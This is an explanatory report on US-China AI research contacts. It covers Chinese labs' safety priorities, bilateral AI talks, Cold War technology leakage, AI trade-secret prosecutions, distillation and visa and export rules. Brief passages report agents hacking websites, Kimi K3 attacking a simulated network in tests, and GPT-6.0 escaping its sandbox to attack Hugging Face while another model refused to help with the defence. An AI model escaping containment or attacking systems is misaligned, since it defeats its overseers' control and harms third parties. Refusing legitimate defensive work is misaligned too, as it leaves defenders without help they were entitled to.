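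The definition matches the one Alvin Wang Graylin heard in Shanghai and is close to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The two industries differ more over what they expect AGI to lead to. Many Americans who use the term also expect such systems to become hard to control, but the Chinese researchers who joked about being replaced did not seem to expect this.

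Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers are not indifferent to safety. A developer who trained agents told the visitors that the main difficulty was stopping the agents from hacking websites. The team had written its own safety framework, borrowing from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Technicians had been working on the problem for months before China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued its guidance on agents. They seem to have acted because a misbehaving agent was an immediate problem for their product. This focus on immediate problems may also explain why the same people had no interest in superintelligence.

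By July, Graylin's contacts were describing safety at the leading labs mainly as compliance with rules, which developers followed and found burdensome. He adds that the rules mostly concern whether a model's output is politically acceptable. A lab could obey them all without checking whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. Loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities, though some safety institutes were paying it more attention.

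Graylin's contacts also argued that labs with more chips would do more safety testing. That may be true, but a lab given more chips could use them all to train a bigger model.

The visitors also saw an expert fall back on the official position. In a conference room, a respected Chinese policy specialist told them that safety researchers were concerned because ordinary individuals, not only companies, could now push frontier models forward. The Lingua Sinica writer then asked whether open-source models worried the specialist personally. After a brief pause, the specialist said "no" and gave the familiar argument that open source helps poorer countries develop.

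### Whose account describes the labs

| Source | Best evidence of | Main weakness | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior scientists in track-two talks | Ideas that may reach Beijing's leaders | They do not run the companies | An official rule that adopts one of their red lines |
| Frameworks and safety institutes | Which risks China's specialists can test for | No known power to stop a release | A company delaying a model because of their tests |
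| Working researchers | Daily priorities in the labs | They are often junior, and visitors met only a few | Similar accounts from former staff |

The working researchers are probably the best guide to what the companies did in 2026. They had little reason to invent a low opinion of safety research, since voicing one does nothing for a lab's reputation abroad. Moonshot's products also fit what its technicians said, since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking a simulated network in the government tests. However, weak safeguards can also come from haste or lack of skill, and technicians do not decide when to release a model. A founder who never met the visitors might be more or less cautious than his staff.

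Graylin and Triolo describe the same conference differently, partly because they asked about different organisations. Graylin reports the labs' priorities, whereas Triolo, who spoke on a panel about international cooperation, describes the institutes. People who attend safety panels are not typical of the industry in any country. Together the accounts suggest that China has more and better safety specialists than it did in 2025, but that these specialists have yet to gain much influence over the companies.

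A visitor can learn more about how researchers handle safety in practice by asking about specific events. It is easy to say yes to "Do you take safety seriously?" but harder to answer "When did a test last delay a release, and who decided?" with a slogan. If a researcher cannot think of an example, that is also informative.

### A Chinese visitor reading American labs

The same kinds of evidence could mislead a Chinese visitor to San Francisco. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two months later OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. A visitor who read only these documents would have expected the industry to be very cautious.

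In May 2024 both leaders of that team left OpenAI. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. Here too staff described the company's priorities better than its announcements did. But a visitor who relied only on Leike would have heard from someone who had just quit over the issue, and would have learned little about the tests OpenAI was still running.

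The visitor would also meet an unrepresentative set of people. Americans who worry about AI write about it and give interviews, so they are easier to find than colleagues who never think about it. The visitor could easily overestimate how common the worry is. In Beijing, where researchers have less reason to speak up, a foreigner is more likely to underestimate it.

Incidents can also show a rival's norms, though they are hard to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.0 model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked Hugging Face. Kristy Loke reports in the Asia Society's collection that an American model refused to help with the defence, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was used instead. The refusal probably came from a rule against helping hackers, so it is evidence that the model's developer had a norm and enforced it, though badly in this case. A Chinese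 reader might instead conclude that American safety rules are for show, since they restrained a defender while an American model was attacking.

### What the official dialogue has produced

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new round of talks. One argument for it, made by former American officials, was that safety talks would show Washington China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

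The new talks began in September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to a commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents.

Even the two governments' accounts of this agreement differ. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. According to the quotations in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China's State Council published nearly the same text with "AI" throughout. The difference could cause confusion, because the Moonshot technicians who dismissed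 the dangers of superintelligence meant a machine far beyond human ability, while an American official now uses the same word for a chatbot.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that happens, officials would learn which dangers the other side tests for, and perhaps how it responds to bad results. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

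Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. In one interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. An automatic gun that shoots down drones would break the first rule and might satisfy the second. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

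By early December, the dialogue had produced a promise to keep talking, a warning channel without public rules and a loosely worded understanding about weapons. Each government could still learn a good deal by negotiating the channel's rules, because both would have to name the events they consider serious. Both might list a model that escapes its sandbox, and Beijing might add one that spreads forbidden political content.

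Participants at one session in Shanghai proposed starting with a shared list of incident types and a common form for reporting them. Their model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which gave American and Soviet warships rules for operating near each other that did not depend on trust. Graylin found the idea practical, but he doubted that Washington had officials in place to run it. His Chinese contacts doubted that the United States would keep its word.

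## How much technology leaks through scientists

In 1962 Amos Wylie demanded proof that Soviet visits did the United States more good than harm, and James McGrath never supplied it. Twenty years later the Corson panel looked for proof of harm but could not measure how much damage scientists had done, although, according to the National Academies, the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave the whole panel secret briefings and six members fuller ones.

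### Why the panel could not measure the damage

The panel described four steps from loss to harm: attempt, transfer, absorption and military gain. The process can stop at any of them. For example, a host can refuse a visitor's request, or the visitor can take home a blueprint that no factory there can use.

To measure the harm done through universities, an analyst would have to trace many pieces of information from American laboratories to Moscow and then into particular weapons. The panel thought this would be hard even between two American companies, where an investigator could interview everyone involved. American intelligence agencies had also barely started. The committee responsible was given the job only in late 1981, and its list of incidents did not yet show how much came from each source.

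The panel therefore relied on indirect evidence. Admiral Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director, told the Senate in May 1982 that Soviet and East European intelligence services had collected about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology that Moscow acquired. Most of the rest came from legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organisations. Only "a small percentage" came through scientists and students. But the two figures can overlap, because the first is based on who collected the technology and the second on the channel it came through. Technology collected by a KGB officer who toured laboratories as a physicist could count towards both.

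The panel also asked every intelligence agency for evidence that information from American academic sources had damaged national security, but none had a specific case. The panel admitted that people could interpret this in different ways, since the evidence was incomplete and anecdotal.

### Abuses by visitors, and a forecast

The agencies had evidence that some visitors from the Soviet bloc worked outside their agreed field, spent unexplained hours in libraries or tried to get around travel limits, and that one or two took part in plainly illegal intelligence work. The panel found these incidents disturbing but could not connect any of them to a Soviet weapon.

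Visitors also had a personal reason to collect information. The panel thought almost all Soviet technical visitors arrived with instructions, and it saw evidence that the quality of their reports might affect whether they could travel again. Even a physicist with no interest in spying might therefore take careful notes on his hosts' equipment.

The intelligence agencies expected Moscow to pay more attention to universities. Soviet collectors increasingly wanted new technologies that came straight from research, and American universities were doing more work on manufacturing processes. The agencies also thought that tighter controls on companies would push collectors towards campuses. The panel replied that basic science would help the Soviet military only in the long run, that Moscow could get much of it from other countries, and that the other channels were still far from closed. It declined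 to make its own forecast.

### The Farewell documents

Much better evidence already existed but was secret. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel and engineer who evaluated the technology his colleagues collected, had passed about 4,000 documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. The documents named more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB's technology-collecting arm. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov in July 1981. Weiss, who served on Reagan's National Security Council staff, tells the story in *The Farewell Dossier*.

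Weiss also recalls how Line X used détente-era scientific delegations. About a third of one agricultural delegation of 100 were known or suspected intelligence officers. A guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Another group obtained visas to visit a watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before arriving to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to its itinerary. The late request was legal and left the Defense Department no time to object.

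In September 1985 the Pentagon published many of the Soviet programme's own statistics. The New York Times (1985) reported that they came largely from internal Soviet documents, and Vetrov was probably the main source. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985) reported that the number of American academic centres Moscow targeted rose from about 20 to more than 60 between the late 1970s and the early 1980s. Moscow mostly wanted applied technology and engineering from them, not basic research. The agencies had therefore correctly forecast what Moscow would attempt.

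The Soviet Academy of Sciences and two state committees that dealt with scientists abroad accounted for about 20 percent of the Soviet military industry's requests that collectors fully met. But they supplied only about 5 percent of the acquisitions that Moscow considered most significant. The KGB, the GRU (Soviet military intelligence) and their East European partners were involved in about 90 percent of those acquisitions.

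The 5 percent figure probably understates how much technology leaked through people who came as scientists, because some KGB officers used academic exchanges as cover. But the Pentagon published the report to argue for tighter protection, so it had no reason to play down the role of universities.

Moscow also picked out at least 35 conferences worldwide as sources. The Soviets estimated that information from seven of them saved about 100 person-years of research, while documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved more than 1,000. Both estimates are rough, and Soviet managers tended to inflate their savings, but they probably had as much reason to exaggerate one as the other.

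Collectors often did not need to meet anyone, because about 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents they obtained each year were unclassified. NASA documents and studies by its contractors were the most important unclassified source on aerospace.

The evidence conflicts on how well the Soviet Union absorbed foreign technology. The Pentagon estimated that imported and smuggled equipment had helped cut the Soviet lag in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six. But Roald Sagdeev, who had advised Mikhail Gorbachev on science, wrote in 1994 that Soviet computers and microelectronics had trailed Western standards by 15 years. The Pentagon was better placed to count the equipment going into Soviet laboratories, but Sagdeev had worked inside the Soviet system, and a country can acquire thousands of machines and still struggle to make good chips.

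The theft also gave Washington insight into Soviet weaknesses, because Vetrov's documents included a list of what Line X still wanted. Weiss proposed using the list to feed the KGB doctored products, and he reports that flawed chips ended up in Soviet military equipment. He judged the operation a great success, though he may have been generous because it was his idea.

### "Security by accomplishment"

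The Corson panel preferred what it called "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy". Under security by accomplishment, a country stays safe mainly by advancing faster than its rivals and accepts that some of its knowledge will reach them. The panel argued that controls would slow American research, cost high-technology firms sales and make it harder for universities to train scientists. It also argued that secrecy would fail in the long run because the Soviet Union had many other ways to get the information.

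The strength of this argument depends on how much controls delay a rival and how much they slow the country that imposes them. If the rival simply copies the leader after a delay, the difference in capability between them is roughly

gap = leader's speed × rival's delay

Suppose the delay is eight months. Controls that lengthened it to ten months but slowed the leader by 10 percent would widen the gap by about 12 percent. If they lengthened the delay by only half a month, with the same slowdown, the gap would shrink by about 4 percent. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, and this calculation leaves out anything the leader could learn from the rival's own ideas.

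Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that no country can keep a lasting lead in AI, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He is arguing against giving up safety rules for speed, but if moving faster gains a country so little, the case for relying on accomplishment to stay ahead is also weaker. The gap has been more durable when measured in time. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, because American labs keep releasing stronger models. A country can therefore hold a lead of a few months for years if it keeps improving its models.

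The panel accepted that some work should be classified and proposed criteria for limiting access to a small amount of university research.

### What a researcher can carry home in memory

An official deciding whether to stop a meeting should ask how much of the knowledge at stake could leave in someone's head.

Published ideas spread easily. A good researcher can explain GRPO, a training method DeepSeek published, on a whiteboard in ten minutes, but the listener could have learned the same thing from the paper.

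People also carry know-how, though it takes much longer to pass on. An engineer who has trained large models knows how to keep thousands of chips working when some of them fail, and which odd results are worth investigating. In *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition*, a RAND study for the Corson panel, Alexander (1982) called know-how "what does not get into the journals". He thought it was often the most important part of a transfer and the part most often missing. Even with an American device in front of them, Soviet engineers usually took years to copy it. Many complained that this set their own science back by almost as long, though Alexander noted that the complaint might be self-serving.

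Alexander considered know-how easier to control than theory because it usually passes only when its owner makes an effort to teach it. This is true of visitors, who need a host's help. But an employee who changes jobs can teach the new employer everything they know, and the former employer would have trouble proving in court that any of it was secret.

A programmer can remember how a system works and write a similar one, but can't reproduce thousands of files from memory. *Control of Soviet access to computer technology*, a 1985 draft from Stanford's AI laboratory, argues that having exact copies of hardware and software saves enormous time and money compared with knowing their general principles, but that a copier has to keep getting updated versions. An AI lab's code changes every day, so a single stolen copy also loses value quickly.

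Nobody can memorise a model's weights, since reading out a trillion of them at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. But at one byte each, they would fit on a portable drive.

| Knowledge | How much a researcher can carry in memory | What the recipient still needs | How it can spread without a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | Nearly all | Engineers and chips | Papers |
| Engineering know-how | Most of it, but teaching it takes months | Similar machines and people to train | Partly through open-source software |
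| Code | The design and a few key passages | The files, then later versions | Hacking, or open release |
| Model weights | None | The file and chips to run it | Hacking, or open release |

Restricting visits, especially long ones, therefore protects know-how. Code and weights need good computer security regardless of who visits.

### Two prosecutions

The best-known AI trade-secret case involved Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's own AI chips, the software that lets thousands of chips work together, and a networking card. Meanwhile a Chinese start-up discussed making him its chief technology officer, and he then founded his own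 company in China. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Less than two weeks before resigning in December 2023, he downloaded the documents to his own computer.

A jury convicted the former Google engineer in January 2026 of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to his application for a Shanghai government talent programme and said he meant to help two state-controlled organisations. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for insufficient evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*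 quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less a day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). He is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The list includes five Chinese entities (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

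Ding committed a serious crime by stealing Google's technology, and he got it onto his own computer, but it is less clear whether it went any further. His lawyer told the jury that Ding never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence lawyer has an interest in saying so, but the public evidence does not show that anyone in China built anything from the documents.

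A ban on conferences or visits would not have stopped Ding, because he had access to Google's systems as an employee. Google might have caught him sooner by monitoring for large uploads to personal accounts, a check that would work just as well on a disgruntled American employee.

Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at a company in southern California, pleaded guilty to one count of theft and received a much longer sentence of 46 months. The US Department of Justice said Gong, a dual US-Chinese citizen, had transferred more than 3,600 files. The stolen trade secrets included technology for detecting missile launches and helping fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. This case also depended on files, though it did not involve AI.

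Court cases are a poor guide to how much know-how leaks. Prosecutors can use computer records to prove that somebody copied a file, but they can seldom prove what a departing engineer remembered and explained to new colleagues. The cases may therefore make theft look like a larger share of the loss than it is.

### Routes that need no contact

China's developers can get a great deal of American technology without meeting an American researcher. The simplest way is to read published work, and the Soviet experience suggests that this can yield a lot. The Soviet government employed tens of thousands of people to search unclassified foreign material. An AI lab can do much the same with a small team and translation software. But the leading American labs now publish few details of their best models, which makes other methods more attractive.

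In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer's model can learn the stronger model's way of solving problems without access to the stronger model's weights or code. The developer still needs chips and a reasonable model to start from, and the answers reveal little about how to design or run a large training job.

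In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House later accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and agreed to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

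Anthropic competes with the accused companies, but it is the only company that could have seen this traffic. The numbers measure attempts and transfers, but how much the Chinese models improved as a result is as hard to establish now as the military value of Soviet thefts was in 1982. Chinese labs also have capable researchers and might have reached similar results on their own, more slowly.

Chips also reach Chinese labs despite US export controls. The labs have rented some of the best chips from cloud companies abroad, and others have arrived illegally. The Next Web reported that American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, and that Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation.

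Nobody has published statistics like the Farewell ones for Chinese AI, so the share each route contributes is unknown. Chips seem to matter most, since the labs' staff repeatedly asked visitors for access to better ones. Know-how probably comes next, carried mainly by people who take jobs in China, and short visits are likely near the bottom. A government that cancels conference visas but lets labs rent the best chips is therefore restricting the less important route.

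### When the rival's methods are worth copying

The Corson panel assumed that the United States was ahead and that most scientific information would therefore flow to the Soviet Union. That assumption weakens as a rival catches up. The United States kept its research on magnetic fusion secret until 1958, when scientists from India, Britain and the Soviet Union showed that they had their own results. Alexander observes that control then became much less feasible and collaboration more valuable. A decade later, Princeton rebuilt its main fusion machine to a Soviet design.

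Something similar has begun in AI, at least among American developers who publish their work. DeepSeek described the training method GRPO in a paper in February 2024. A year later, the Allen Institute for AI used it in place of an older method to retrain one of its Tülu models, and reported better results in mathematics. The paper was public all that time, but few American developers paid GRPO much attention until DeepSeek's R1 made it famous. They might have benefited sooner if they had read Chinese papers more closely.

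American companies have also used Chinese models directly. Prime Intellect, the start-up whose employee Florian Brand joined the 2026 tour, built its INTELLECT-3 model in 2025 on a base model from Z.ai. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes coding tools, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Nvidia trained some of its Nemotron models on answers from DeepSeek's R1. That was distillation too, but DeepSeek's licence allows it.

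Some methods move between the United States and China in both directions. Moonshot took up the Muon optimizer, which Keller Jordan had developed in the United States, and worked out how to make it stable on much larger models. It published the changes, so American labs could adopt them.

These examples are weak evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which rarely explain their training in enough detail for outsiders to trace where a method came from. They may use many Chinese ideas or almost none. But their engineers can read the same papers, and a chip shortage has given Chinese labs a strong reason to find cheaper ways to train and run models, which would save American companies money too.

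Alexander thought that knowing what others in a field are doing, including their mistakes, helps followers more than leaders. American labs build the strongest models but are behind in some methods for saving computing power, so contact can now bring them technology as well as insight. Beijing has noticed the value of what its labs give away, and in July 2026 it considered restricting exports of advanced models. It faced much the same choice between accomplishment and secrecy the Corson panel had put to Washington.

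## The rules on visas, data exports and foreign travel

Suppose a third-year doctoral student at Shanghai Jiao Tong University spends most of her week as an intern at a private AI lab. A workshop in California accepts her paper on training models with fewer chips and invites her to present it in spring 2027. The Chinese government can stop her from leaving because it worries about what she might tell Americans and whether she will come home, and the US government can keep her out because it worries about what she might learn.

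### Permission to leave China

Since early 2026, Chinese agencies have required some AI specialists at private companies to get official permission, known as exit approval, before traveling abroad. The requirement applies to people in advanced AI work whom officials consider strategically important, at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Beijing had long restricted travel by academics, nuclear scientists and managers of state-owned companies, but its restrictions had not reached this far into private AI firms.

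Outsiders do not know exactly who needs approval. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, lists founders, researchers and executives but says it is unclear whether the requirement depends on seniority or role. Specialists seem to learn that the rule covers them from an official or an employer. Some companies have asked top researchers to hand in their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

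In September 2026 Beijing extended the rule to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Even short private trips require approval, according to *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) in the Slovenian magazine Monitor. The purpose is presumably to make emigration harder, since an executive whose family is in China has a reason to return. A new regulation on exit and entry also took effect in mid-September, which China's State Council said was meant to protect national sovereignty, security and development interests.

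An intern is probably too junior for the list. But the interns Kevin Xu met in 2026 had the same access to data and chips as permanent staff, so a lab that fears leaks has some reason to include them. Before she accepts the invitation, the student should ask her lab and university whether she needs exit approval. If she does, she may not be able to find out how long it takes.

### What she may tell an American audience

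On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would control the deployment of a restricted model abroad but would not restrict foreigners' access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

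The ministry had not issued a final list by early December. Until it does, exporters must register any export of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemption should protect most of the student's talk, because her paper will be online before the workshop. But someone in the audience may ask which methods she tried first and why they failed, and the answer may be unpublished. It isn't clear whether officials would treat a spoken answer as an export. Her lab's confidentiality agreement probably forbids her from answering anyway, so she and the lab should agree beforehand on what she may discuss.

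Datasets have separate rules. In China, the Cyberspace Administration must approve exports of "important data", a category the authorities define, and of personal information about more than a million people. Data from academic cooperation is exempt if it contains neither. In the United States, a Justice Department rule has since April 2025 limited commercial deals that would give Chinese organisations or residents access to bulk data about Americans, such as the genomes of more than 100 people or the health records of more than 10,000. Federally funded research is exempt. Both countries' rules could affect companies that want to train a medical model together, but they would not affect a student who takes a set of mathematics problems abroad.

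### A visa for four days or for three months

The student would normally apply for a B-1 business visitor visa to attend a conference. An American consular officer can refuse her if she does not show that she intends to go home. The officer can also ask Washington to review an applicant in a sensitive field, under an older law against visitors who come to break export rules. A review can last for months, so she might not get a visa until after the workshop.

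Proclamation 10043, the best-known American restriction on Chinese researchers, does not apply to this visa. President Trump signed it in May 2020, and it covers only F and J visas, which are for students and exchange visitors. It would matter if her host in California invited her to work in his laboratory for three months, because she would then need a J visa.

The White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States to study or do research above undergraduate level if they receive funding from, work for or study at a Chinese organisation that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, or have worked for or studied at one in the past. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. The Secretary of State decides who is covered, and the State Department has not published a list of the organisations.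 The proclamation exempts permanent residents, the spouses of American citizens, and people in fields that would not help the policy. It has no end date and remains in force.

Because the rule also covers past study, a student can be refused because of a first degree. Someone who studied engineering at a university with military ties and then moved to a civilian one for a doctorate could still be ineligible, unless officials judged the field of the new research harmless.

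The proclamation also affects people already in the United States, because the Secretary of State may revoke their visas. The State Department had cancelled more than 1,000 visas by September 2020. Binghamton University advises Chinese graduate students who might meet the criteria to think carefully before travelling, because they might not get a new visa or be able to return. An AI student in New York may therefore decline to present a paper in Singapore.

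The student's university can also complicate the visit. In July 2026 the Pentagon put Shanghai Jiao Tong and Fudan on its list of foreign institutions engaging in "problematic activities". Of the 130 institutions on the list, 88 are Chinese, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). The Pentagon uses the list to assess research that it funds, and a listing does not make a university's students ineligible for visas. But a consular officer may take it into account, and a professor with a Defense Department grant may decide that hosting a student from Shanghai for three months is not worth the trouble.

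Stricter rules for long research stays than for short visits make some sense, because know-how passes mainly during long stays. The unpublished list is harder to defend, because applicants and universities cannot tell in advance whom it affects.

### What her hosts may show her

The US government also regulates what technology the student's hosts can share with her after she arrives. Sharing controlled technology with her counts as a "deemed export" to China, on the same principle that officials invoked against the bubble-memory meeting in 1980. This includes sending a file, explaining a process or letting her inspect equipment closely. The host must apply to the Commerce Department for a licence.

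Much ordinary machine learning needs no export licence, but some technology for making advanced chips does. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have extended controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, but four months later it said it would not enforce the rule.

None of this should restrict the workshop. The export rules do not cover published information, including what speakers present at an open conference. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A professor whose sponsor can veto publication may lose the exemption. The exemption covers only the knowledge that the research produces, so if a chip company lends the laboratory a confidential design, that design remains subject to the export rules.

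The policy behind the exemption is NSDD-189, a directive that President Reagan signed in September 1985 and that grew out of the debate the Corson panel had joined. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify any research it needs to keep secret. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive, and there is no public sign that anyone has withdrawn it. But it allows restrictions under "applicable U.S. statutes", which include the export and immigration laws. It therefore gives an American professor some protection against being told not to publish, but doesn't help a Chinese co-author who cannot get a visa.

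Companies can seldom rely on the exemption, because they do not plan to publish most of what they know. If someone from OpenAI invites the student to the office after the workshop, the company should check what she might see on the way to the meeting room. It does not need to do this if they discuss her paper in a café.

Which sanctions apply depends on the organisation the student represents. The Treasury's list of blocked people and companies is the strictest, and Americans may have almost no dealings with anyone on it. Under the Commerce Department's less strict Entity List, Americans need a licence to send listed organisations goods, software or unpublished technology that falls under US export rules, but they may talk to their staff and give them published papers. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025. If the student works there, her hosts should be stricter about sharing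 unpublished code with her than with an intern from an unlisted lab, even if the code is not sensitive. NeurIPS got into trouble in March 2026 because its handbook treated less strict lists as if they were the Treasury's.

### If she wants to stay

In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke visas" held by Chinese students, including those in critical fields and those with links to the Communist Party. The Asian Law Caucus, a civil-rights group, objected in *Trump’s New Assault on Chinese Students and Scholars Betrays Americans’ Core Values* that the government had not explained its grounds or process.

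The policy soon changed, and Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, roughly twice the number then in the country. In August 2026 an official described a new plan to cancel up to 200,000 visas over time (Martínez-Beltrán, 2026, *Trump administration plans to revoke up to 200,000 visas, official says*). The plan covers all kinds of visas and is not aimed at China, and experts thought it was largely for show. A Chinese AI student deciding whether to accept an American offer therefore can't predict what the policy will be in the second year of the degree.

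Another change would have affected almost every foreign doctoral student. Since 1978 students and exchange visitors had been able to stay until they finished their programmes. In July 2026 the administration replaced this with fixed terms of up to four years (China Daily, *White House tightens rules for visa holders*, 2026; Chen, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*, 2026). An American doctorate often takes longer than four years, so many students would have had to ask immigration officials for an extension during their research. A federal judge suspended the rule on 14 September, according to the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause*, so the old arrangement applies until the court decides.

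If an American company hired the student directly from Shanghai, it would usually need an H-1B visa for her. In September 2025 Trump required employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition of this kind. The fee generally didn't apply to people who changed status inside the United States, so a Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Berkeley would usually have been exempt, while an engineer at Moonshot who had to collect a visa abroad would not. This is odd if the United States wants to learn about Chinese labs, because the engineer knows far more about them.

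A federal judge upheld the H-1B fee in December 2025, in a suit by the US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities (AAU), according to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Upholds Trump Administration $100,000 Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2025). Another court then struck it down. In July 2026 an appeals court refused to let the government keep it in force during the appeal, according to an online guide to the fee. Trump renewed it anyway in the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026).

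The renewal lasts until 21 September 2027, but the court order still blocked the fee in late September 2026, when Brown Immigration Law updated its page *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2025). The dispute continues, and the American Institute of Physics lists a court document from 30 September and an August notice from the Department of Homeland Security about a fee for certain H-1B petitions. The government may therefore also be trying to impose the charge by ordinary regulation. Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, reports that the administration added other limits on hiring skilled foreigners at the same time.

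Both countries' rules become stricter the longer she plans to stay.

| Her plan | Chinese rules | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Present by video | Export rules for anything unpublished; her lab's consent | No visa; sanctions matter only if her lab is on the Treasury's list |
| Spend four days at the workshop | The same, plus exit approval if officials consider her important | B-1 visa, perhaps with a security review |
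| Spend three months in a university laboratory | The same, with more reason for officials to object | J visa; Proclamation 10043 may bar her; licence needed for controlled technology |
| Join an American AI company | The same, and her employer may hold her passport | Usually an H-1B visa; the $100,000 fee is blocked for now; licence needed for controlled technology |

A researcher who gives a talk by video avoids most of the rules, but the audience learns little beyond what is already in her paper. Nobody can ask her over lunch how her lab decides who can use its chips.

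### Americans going to China

An American AI engineer does not need exit approval to visit Beijing, so the 2026 tour could go ahead without US officials deciding who was too important to travel. But US export law still applies, because describing controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in Beijing counts as an ordinary export. Since 2022 Americans have also needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they contribute only their own experience.

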